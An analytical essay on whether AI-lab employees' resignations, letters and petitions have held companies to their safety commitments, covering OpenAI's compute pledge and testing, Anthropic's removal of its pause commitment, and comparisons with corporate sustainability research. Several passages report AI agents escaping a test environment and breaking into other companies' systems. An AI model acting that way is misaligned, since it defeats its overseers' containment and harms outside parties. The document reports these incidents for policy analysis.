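Employees of AI developers have resigned in public, talked to journalists and signed open letters often enough that the results can be compared. The protest that changed the most had nothing to do with a broken safety promise. The comparison here considers whether each protest identified a gap between what the company had promised and what it did, whether the company answered, and whether it then acted differently.

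### A threat to leave that worked

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and was supposed to put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned five days after his removal. Fortune (2025) attributes his return to pressure from employees and investors. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

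Nearly everyone signed, so the board couldn't have replaced those who left. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was believable. The demand was also simple enough for a handful of people to meet in an afternoon. In the cost model, replacing 700 people at $3 million each would cost $2.1 billion, but this understates the threat because a company that loses nine-tenths of its staff in a week has hardly anyone left to train the replacements.

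Staff were not solely responsible for Altman's return, because investors also wanted him back. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter calling for his return. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without him.

The result may well have been bad for safety. The board was the only body that could overrule the chief executive, and Westphal and Zajac found more decoupling where chief executives had more power over their boards. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Altman's allies have since filled the board, and an inquiry into the allegations behind his removal never produced a written report. But the signatories weren't necessarily voting against safety. The board had explained very little, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed the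 letter too. A safety researcher could reasonably have thought a mass move to Microsoft would be worse than Altman's return.

Employees can force an AI developer to reverse a major decision within a week, but they did so when their convictions, their financial interests and the investors' wishes all favored the reversal. Enforcing an expensive clause of a safety framework would usually set their convictions against both their financial interests and the investors' wishes.

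### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a public, numerical safety commitment, though not part of a safety framework, and computing power is one of the most expensive resources an AI developer can commit.

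The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

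Leike didn't say how much computing power the team had received. Within days, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received what OpenAI promised. The New Yorker later put the figure at around 1% to 2%, mostly on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

That looks like a plain breach, but on a narrow reading of the promise the team might have been on schedule. An even split over four years would be 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power had since tripled, to take an invented figure, that 5% would be only about 1.7% of the new total. Few people who heard the promise would have understood it that way, and the team's leaders evidently didn't feel they had enough computing power.

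Five senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge, and it replied that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. This broader reading made the pledge much harder to check, because work that makes a model follow instructions better can count as safety research or as product development. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any accounting of what it included.

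If the reported figures are right, the pledge nearly meets the test for a ceremonial clause. It applied whenever the team asked for more chips, it doesn't seem to have changed who got them, and OpenAI kept presenting it as in force.

Eleven days after Leike explained his resignation, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, which later gained the authority to delay a release. That could matter more than extra chips for one team. But the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements came out in the same two weeks, so Leike's resignation was at most one cause. There is no public sign that the resignation got safety researchers more computing power, which is what OpenAI had promised.

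Smaller complaints from that year got less of a response. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very powerful AI had faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo's charge was fairly specific, but the conduct he described didn't contradict any public promise.

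### The week before GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it released that May, into about a week. Some members of the safety team had felt pressured to finish by a launch date that company leaders had already set. One person told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

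This complaint concerned OpenAI's safety framework more directly than Leike's did. The company had published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and GPT-4o was one of the first big releases it covered. If the party was already planned, it is hard to believe a bad result would have delayed the launch.

Still, the complaint didn't show a violation. OpenAI ran the tests, and its framework set no minimum time for them. A spokesperson said that the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An employee who worked on the tests told the newspaper that they had been adequate but rushed, and that the company was rethinking how it did them. The model was apparently far from any threshold that would have prevented its release, so the launch doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a worse result.

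Any rethinking that followed doesn't seem to have given testers more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's newest models had days to do it, compared with months in the past. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation helps less with the slow work of looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for.

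### Resignations in 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left with plans to study poetry. In a public letter, Sharma warned of "interconnected crises" going well beyond AI and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times.

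Sharma's letter didn't name a promise, a decision or a date. A reader could conclude that something was wrong at Anthropic but not what, which is the limitation Hirschman saw in exit. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the substance of the letter, and it's not clear what an answer would have looked like. Later that month the company published the version of its RSP without the pause commitment. Outsiders couldn't tell from the letter whether Sharma was worried about that change.

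Hitzig's complaint was easier to use because people could tell from it which promises to watch and why OpenAI might break them. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and Hitzig argued that the company was building strong incentives "to override its own rules". Hitzig was predicting a gap between OpenAI's promises and its conduct rather than reporting one, and the complaint concerned privacy and manipulation more than catastrophic risk.

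Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and believed neither company was acting responsibly. In a post about the resignation, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

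Coxon came closest to naming a specific gap by claiming that the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The two statements conflict, but outsiders couldn't determine which was right because Anthropic hadn't specified how much speed it would give up or when.

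Neither company commented immediately, but two senior Anthropic researchers did, and largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

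These were remarkable things for current employees to write, but they didn't contradict Anthropic's position. The company has long presented itself as the one that takes the danger most seriously, and it usually justifies building the technology by saying that less careful companies would otherwise lead. An employee who warns that AI might kill everyone is therefore repeating part of Anthropic's argument. Coxon disputed the company's conclusion that it should build the technology despite the danger.

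The post's clearest effects were political. It reached more than 100 million people, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warnings when he promised a bill to pause AI development, but the bill has not become law. New York City's council speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Representatives of large AI companies were also due at the hearing.

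An effect on either company's work is harder to find. On the Tuesday of the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that since 28 August it had been training a model much more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, so it had a lot to lose if investors became worried. Coxon's post reached about as large an audience as any employee could hope for, but it didn't expose a broken promise. Evidence that Anthropic had broken its RSP would probably have worried investors more, because it could have led to fines and lawsuits.

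### The person who wrote the framework

David Robinson, who left OpenAI around the start of October, was far better placed than Coxon to identify a broken clause. He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Someone in that job would normally know which tests were run before a release and what the company had said about them.

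Robinson's essay in The Atlantic was nevertheless about how OpenAI worked, not about whether it had followed its rules. Robinson wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that its staff were smart and tried to make good choices, but that it didn't take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson wanted AI developers to have several layers of safeguards, as nuclear power stations do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In an interview with Simon (2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken".

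The essay did point to a concrete failure, the escape of OpenAI's models from their testing environment that summer. But press accounts don't mention Robinson accusing OpenAI of breaking the framework. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't broken it, or the evidence was confidential, or Robinson no longer thought the problem lay in the framework. A company can finish every test and publish every report while running the tests on computers that its models can break out of. The complaint about trial and error fits that kind of means-ends gap better than it fits a skipped test.

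OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible, and the tighter security addresses part of Robinson's complaint. But none of them includes a date, number or decision that an employee could later compare with what the company did.

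### A petition that the companies supported

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition, had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported on it and 1,293 two days after its publication, by Notebookcheck's count. By September there were more than 1,300. A tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* compares the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

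| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough and include people in sales and other roles far from research. Even so, far fewer of OpenAI's staff signed a petition on AI risk (about 3%) than threatened to leave in support of Altman in November 2023 (more than 90%), although signing the petition didn't require them to give up anything.

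The petition didn't accuse any company of breaking a promise or ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so employees can hardly have been using it to pressure OpenAI into something the company opposed.

Some critics thought the wording was too soft. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity, so readers and signatories could understand it differently. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* acknowledges that this ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many prominent signatures. Both points seem right, since a stronger text would have attracted fewer executives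 but might have committed those who signed to something.

The petition is also hard to reconcile with the companies' own frameworks. Its signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Yet most of the frameworks METR counted set conditions for halting development, and these clauses would usually require a developer to halt alone. Such pressure doesn't make stopping impossible, but a chief executive who signs that sentence is warning in advance that a unilateral pause would be very hard to carry out. If an employee later demands one, the company may cite the petition in response.

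Company leaders did more than endorse the petition. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him. At the end of the month, leading AI executives met at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts. They presented this as self-regulation, an alternative to government rules. The signatories had asked for government help with an international effort. The executives' commitments were more immediate than that but easier for the companies to abandon.

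### Protests and accidents in the same months

The companies' own models were causing alarm throughout this period, which makes it difficult to tell what the staff achieved. The order of events helps a little:

- 4 June: Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Anthropic reported similar incidents about a week later.
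- 28 July: Employees published "Pacing the Frontier".
- September: Coxon resigned, and Amodei called for a slowdown.
- Start of October: Robinson's essay appeared.

Nolan describes the companies' pauses in training as partly a response to the concerns that led to the petition. The sequence of events suggests the accidents mattered more. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. When they disclosed their incidents, both companies also announced that they were pausing some evaluations, and OpenAI's disclosure came a week before the petition.

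The idea of pacing was not new to the leaders either. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism nearly two months before the petition, and its chief executive, Amodei, had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. When Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the petition in August, his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) listed the break-ins first among his reasons. The accidents probably prompted many of the signatures as well as the leaders' statements.

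Staff may still have had influence. Leaders may have taken these positions because worried employees had argued for them in private for years, and a petition could have made it safer for Altman to agree with Amodei in public. A change that employees had asked for and that the accidents didn't obviously call for would be evidence of staff influence. The tighter security and extra monitoring that OpenAI listed in its reply to Robinson aren't such evidence, because any company would want them after its models had broken into someone else's computers.

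The most expensive safety decision of the autumn has no visible connection to a protest. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model in the week of Robinson's essay, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The tests were not ceremonial, at least on that occasion, because the company acted on the result. Any credit due to employees probably belongs to those who ran the tests and reported the failure, not to anyone who resigned. OpenAI's leaders also remembered the recent break-ins and knew journalists were watching closely, so they might have responded differently to the same result in a quieter month.

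### Specific breaches and general alarm

| Protest | Gap identified | Company's answer | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | None on safety | Board gave in | Altman returned; three directors left |
| Leike and the computing pledge, 2024 | 1–2% of computing power reported, 20% promised | Pledge covered the whole company | New board committee; no known increase in computing power |
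| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Tests squeezed into about a week | Denied cutting corners | Later testers reportedly had only days |
| Sharma, February 2026 | None specific | None of substance | Nothing visible |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Leaders backed pacing, after accidents |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Racing ahead of safety, no clause named | No immediate comment | Political attention |
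| Robinson, October 2026 | Too little care, no clause named | Listed security improvements | Nothing clearly due to the essay |

Only the complaints about computing power and GPT-4o compare a specific commitment with what the company did. Both were made about OpenAI in 2024, and the decisive details came from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Leike made the general charge under his own name, but the figure came from others.

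Most of the 2026 statements are general warnings from named people. This may be partly because changes to exit agreements freed former employees to criticise their companies but not to publish confidential test results, so they write about culture, racing and extinction. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also asked for future guarantees and, as far as press accounts show, didn't allege a broken clause.

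Outsiders made the more precise accusations that year, such as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. They had only public documents to work with, but could quote them freely. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have reached the "critical" level in its framework, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether they had, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

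Insiders may have alleged no broken clauses because there were few to report, and the record leaves out whatever employees settled privately before anyone resigned. But companies quickly and fully met only one demand in disputes over their treatment of safety critics, and it was among the most specific. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms within days of their exposure. This was a much smaller concession than giving up a fifth of its computing power or delaying a launch.

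## Did employees constrain the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped the most demanding promise in its safety framework, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and several employees then discussed it publicly under their own names. This makes it a good test of whether safety-minded staff can hold a company to a demanding promise, or at least affect how the company drops it.

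### The old clause and the new one

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and limits on use. It promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the level they had reached. It expected the next level to bring "difficult, binding constraints" and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

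Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written after the British government called for such policies, says the company adopted its policy "unilaterally". It calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The last version before the rewrite, from May 2025, kept the pause commitment but included an exception in a footnote. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic also promised to prepare "internal stakeholders" for the possibility of pauses.

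In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger protections for more capable models, such as security against theft by states, are now mostly recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, under the clause that an employee would find hard to check. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic would then wait until it could do the same. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't require it to pause.

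### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It could have defined them loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would go against the policy's spirit. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

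Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gives the fullest defence of the removal. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted policies to set targets that a company could reach with effort and would be embarrassed to miss. He says this approach had worked for blocking attempts to trick Claude into helping with weapons, which required many teams with other priorities to cooperate.

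Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something about as drastic. He didn't think Anthropic should do that. He expected a lone pause to make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit.

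Karnofsky also argues that a severe penalty for crossing a threshold gives a company a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed one. This worry is realistic, since two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing that threshold would have required a written argument about the risks, not a pause. Still, the company was getting close to the more demanding parts of its policy when it rewrote them.

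### What staff had told outsiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects his account and several replies from staff. When Habryka asked about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, many employees denied that Anthropic had broken it and told him that the RSP was the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers.

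Ruben Bloom, who has also worked on LessWrong, remembers a similar sequence. In 2022 employees justified working at Anthropic by saying that it wouldn't push the frontier, and later they cited the RSP.

Most of this comes from memories of private conversations, without names or dates, but one exchange was public. In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the clause, and called such criticisms "exceedingly lazy". According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause.

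After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that this had been a claim about the text of the 2023 policy, which did state conditions for pausing, and not a prediction that those conditions would never change. Hubinger added that the original case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy.

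Hubinger is right about the literal meaning of the 2023 comment. But the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and the reply would have made any reader more confident that it would.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post went further and said that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who relied on it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, came closest to confirming it when he wrote that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruiting people concerned about safety, although he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. No one in the published exchanges says they took a job because of the pause commitment, so it's impossible to say how many did.

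### How much did the policy promise?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP. The first version allowed updates with board approval, and later versions had the escape clause. On this view, critics are treating the RSP like a contract even though the company openly said it could change.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thought the text could never change, but the 2023 policy also indicated which changes to expect. Anthropic expected most to be "incremental". It could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. Commercial competition and a lack of regulation were foreseeable in 2023, and most people wouldn't call them an extreme emergency.

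The reply is stronger for people who relied on the policy after October 2024, when Anthropic widened the exception to cover less careful competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, conclude that the commitments had always been conditional in principle, but they also think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it. Even the wider exception applied only if another developer reached a threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can reach a threshold first, as long as it isn't clearly ahead.

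So Anthropic promised more than its defenders now suggest, though critics exaggerate if they say it promised never to change the clause. Thomas, who supports the new policy, broadly agrees. He wrote that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those responsible.

### What happened inside the company

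Staff had plenty of warning about the change. According to Thomas, employees across the company could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text were widely visible for at least three months before publication. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and describes the process as long and laborious. He also mentions a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the new public safety goals would motivate the company as strongly as the threat of a delay had.

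Employees had no formal say in the removal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises TIME's report, says that Amodei and the board approved this change unanimously. Mowshowitz heard that the board had approved it only "very recently".

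Anthropic hasn't published a staff survey on the change or a record of objections, and there is no known staff petition against the change. No one who resigned, including Mrinank Sharma earlier that month, is known to have given version 3.0 as the reason. Any of these things could have happened privately.

For about a year, then, employees could see that Anthropic was considering removing the pause commitment while still publishing it, including in two minor updates in the spring of 2025. The public seems to have learned of the plan only from the announcement. If 1,000 employees had known, and each had the 1% chance of speaking out that the cost model assumed, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 1 in 23,000. The obvious explanation is that most saw nothing to expose, because a company may discuss changing its policy, and the old one still applies until the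 board votes. But this means that outsiders can't count on staff to warn them that a company is about to drop a commitment.

### Three readings of the change

There are at least three ways to interpret the staff's part in this, and each predicts something different:

1. Staff made a silent breach too costly. Anthropic should then have changed the clause before it had to obey it, explained itself in public, and prepared its employees first.
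2. Staff agreed with the change. Employees should then have defended it in their own words, and few should have left over it.
3. Staff objected and had no effect. There should then be signs of serious internal opposition, such as leaks, resignations or complaints that leaders ignored.

The first reading fits the sequence of events. Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead. It published its reasons, and employees had seen the drafts.

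But Anthropic had other reasons to be open about removing the commitment. Its policy required it to publish changes before they took effect. A silent breach might also have been illegal in California, though Anthropic now relies on a separate document for its legal obligations. Outside critics such as Habryka had kept the old quotations. Anthropic did not include fear of its own staff among its stated reasons, but it would be odd for a company to announce that.

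Karnofsky's complaints about the old policy are better evidence that employees mattered. He didn't want to keep "eating the daily costs" of it, and he describes people at Anthropic trying to plan for requirements that he considered unreasonable. A purely ceremonial clause wouldn't have disrupted daily work, and leaders could have left it on the website until a model crossed the threshold. Because staff took the clause seriously, it was already affecting their work, which gave the company a reason to remove it early.

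The cost model left out the option of openly dropping an expensive clause. Staff who make it expensive for a company to pretend to follow a clause will get it to comply only if openly dropping the clause is expensive too. If following a clause would cost $300 million, pretending to follow it $400 million and openly dropping it $50 million, the company will drop it. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment, it lost some trust among outsiders, but there was no visible loss of staff.

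A company can also weaken a commitment with a small edit, rather than withdraw it openly or breach it silently. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that run its models, and put that standard into effect the same month. It logged the change and gave reasons, so this wasn't a breach, but few people would notice such an edit. Staff pressure may make a company more open about changing a famous clause but have much less effect on how it handles footnotes.

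The second reading has the most direct support. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with the argument that voluntary slowdowns no longer made sense, but said it was sad that the company had misjudged the political environment. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original policy but considered the new one a substantial improvement. Another employee wrote in an online discussion that a bad enough revision might have convinced him that Anthropic was harmful or that its leaders lacked integrity, but this one didn't.

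These employees seem to have been giving their own views rather than a company line. Thomas said he had three significant complaints about the new policy, and admitted fault on behalf of himself and his colleagues. But they are only a few people, and employees who agreed with the company had less to fear from posting. Those who disagreed may have said so internally, or stayed quiet because they thought leaving would do no good. Habryka notes that senior staff had also become extremely rich, which makes it easier to accept an argument for carrying on.

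There is much less evidence for the third reading. The internal doubts Karnofsky mentions were about how well the new goals would work, and he doesn't say whether anyone fought to keep the pause. Anthropic's staff criticise the company freely on other matters, so if many had objected strongly, there would probably have been at least one resignation or leak over the change. This is only moderately strong evidence, since the staff who minded most may have lost hope of a pause long before. Mowshowitz suggests that the company was unlikely to pause anyway, as do Williams and Freund.

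Most likely, most of the employees who cared about the pause commitment came to agree with removing it, and their earlier belief in it encouraged Anthropic to replace it openly instead of letting it lapse. The first claim is better supported than the second. Neither gives much reason to expect staff to enforce a pause. Employees who care a great deal about safety may also believe that the world is safer with their company at the frontier, in which case they have no reason to defend a commitment that could take it off the frontier.

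### Sincere assurances

The employees who vouched for the old policy may well have meant it. Hubinger apparently expected that the commitments might force a pause, and Thomas's regret would be strange if Thomas had known all along that they wouldn't. Habryka is less charitable about the senior staff, pointing out that they helped draft the policy and were probably involved in changing it, so it's unclear who could have deceived them. He also thinks the commitment helped them by making work at Anthropic more acceptable to their critics.

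Even a sincere employee can accurately report what the policy requires and what colleagues intend, yet have no power over what the board will decide two years later. Outsiders who treat safety-minded staff as a sign that a framework is real may therefore be right about the company's current intentions but wrong about whether the pause clause will hold when it matters. Careful questioning wouldn't have helped Habryka much, since an honest employee in 2023 didn't know what Anthropic would do in 2026.

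Employees can vouch more usefully for what they control. An employee who says "We are committed to pausing" is relying on the board, while one who says "I will resign and say why if we drop this" only has to keep their own word. The employee who mentioned his conditions for losing trust in Anthropic came close to making the second kind of statement. If many staff had publicly attached such a condition to the pause clause in 2023, Anthropic would have found the clause considerably harder to drop, although the staff might have changed their minds along with the company.

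Thomas soon described Anthropic as "committed" to part of the new policy. Habryka objected that the company had just put great effort into explaining that its policy wasn't that sort of promise. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" instead, while Mowshowitz preferred "intending".

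## Are ceremonial safety frameworks costlier than ceremonial sustainability policies?

Many large companies have a sustainability policy, which sets out how they will limit the harm they do to people and the environment. Researchers usually study these policies as corporate social responsibility (CSR), while investors prefer the term ESG (environmental, social and governance). Some of the policies are for show, and misleading people about a company's environmental record is called greenwashing.

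Employees at companies with ceremonial sustainability policies can also notice the gap between policy and practice, complain and quit. If AI developers are a special case, something about their staff or situation must make a ceremonial policy hurt them more than it hurts a bank or a food company. Research on sustainability policies covers thousands of companies, but the evidence on safety frameworks comes from a handful of developers over about three years, so much of the AI side of the comparison is inference.

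### Why similar companies differ

In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals in seven industries. They matched companies of similar size and reach that differed in how fully they carried out their CSR policies. Between 2005 and 2007 they held 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions.

On paper, the companies were nearly identical. All mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published an ethical code and reported on their social and environmental performance. All but one had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to behave responsibly but monitor their own compliance.

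To find out where a company could hide a gap, Crilly and colleagues asked outsiders to rate companies they knew, then compared their ratings with scores from a rating agency that had better data. Outsiders overrated banks and food companies, partly because they gave credit for joining schemes like the Global Compact. They knew most about technology companies and chemicals companies, whose emissions data are public.

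Some of the companies that didn't carry out their policies were faking it. Outsiders couldn't easily check on them, and their executives saw CSR mainly as a way to reduce risk, so they put it under communications or corporate relations and gave it few resources. Others were muddling through, even where the gap between policy and practice was easy to see. Their managers disagreed about what the company owed society, as did outsiders, and local units did what seemed sensible to them.

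Companies that carried out their policies either expected to win business by doing so or had managers who agreed about the company's responsibilities. One of them was a bank, in an industry where companies could easily hide a gap between policy and practice, and its executives didn't see CSR mainly as a source of business. This is encouraging for AI developers, because outsiders can't easily inspect them either, and a shared sense of duty might partly make up for that. But two companies in the extractive industry had the same scores on every factor Crilly and colleagues used to explain the differences, including agreement among managers, and only one of them carried out its policy.

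The interviews inside the companies were with executives, so they provide little evidence of what ordinary staff did. An executive at a food company that had carried out its policy did mention attracting and keeping the right people as a reason for CSR. Safety-minded staff are supposed to have that effect, but this is only one remark.

### Do employees leave?

Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe used job histories from 735 large US companies between 2013 and 2020 to study employee turnover after regulators penalised a company for harming people other than its shareholders, for example through pollution or fraud. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* reports that penalties worth 5% of annual revenue were associated with a 3.93% increase in turnover. A company that would normally lose 1,000 people in a year would lose about 1,039.

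*Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports that departures rose by more than 10% when the violation was of a new kind or affected more states. People at all levels left, and they tended to go to companies with cleaner records. Ratings of company culture on Glassdoor, an employer review site, fell at the same time, which suggests that people were reacting to the misconduct and not only to the company's finances.

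A penalty of 5% of revenue is very large, and employees' response to it was fairly small. DesJardine and Briscoe estimate that replacing the people who left would cost a representative company up to $10 million. If that company had revenue of $10 billion, the penalty would be $500 million, fifty times the upper estimate. In the cost model, too, exposure costs far more than departures. These penalties were also public, whereas most employees have nothing to react to when nobody has exposed a ceremonial policy.

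Employees may also respond to appearances. Ming Leung and colleagues compared turnover at nearly 2,000 US companies with the tone of news coverage about each company's ESG record, using more than 160,000 monthly observations (*Do Employees Value ESG Initiatives?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Companies with better coverage lost fewer people, even after the researchers accounted for a separate measure of ESG performance. Well-run companies may simply get better press and keep their staff for other reasons. But if employees judge their employer partly by its press, a ceremonial policy that gets good coverage will help keep them.

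Two studies are better at separating cause from coincidence. In *When Values Align*, Rice and Schiller (2023) used large natural disasters, which increase corporate donations for reasons largely unrelated to how a company's staff already feel. They found that the donations reduced turnover by 5.9% to 7.8%, and more among employees who had done volunteer work.

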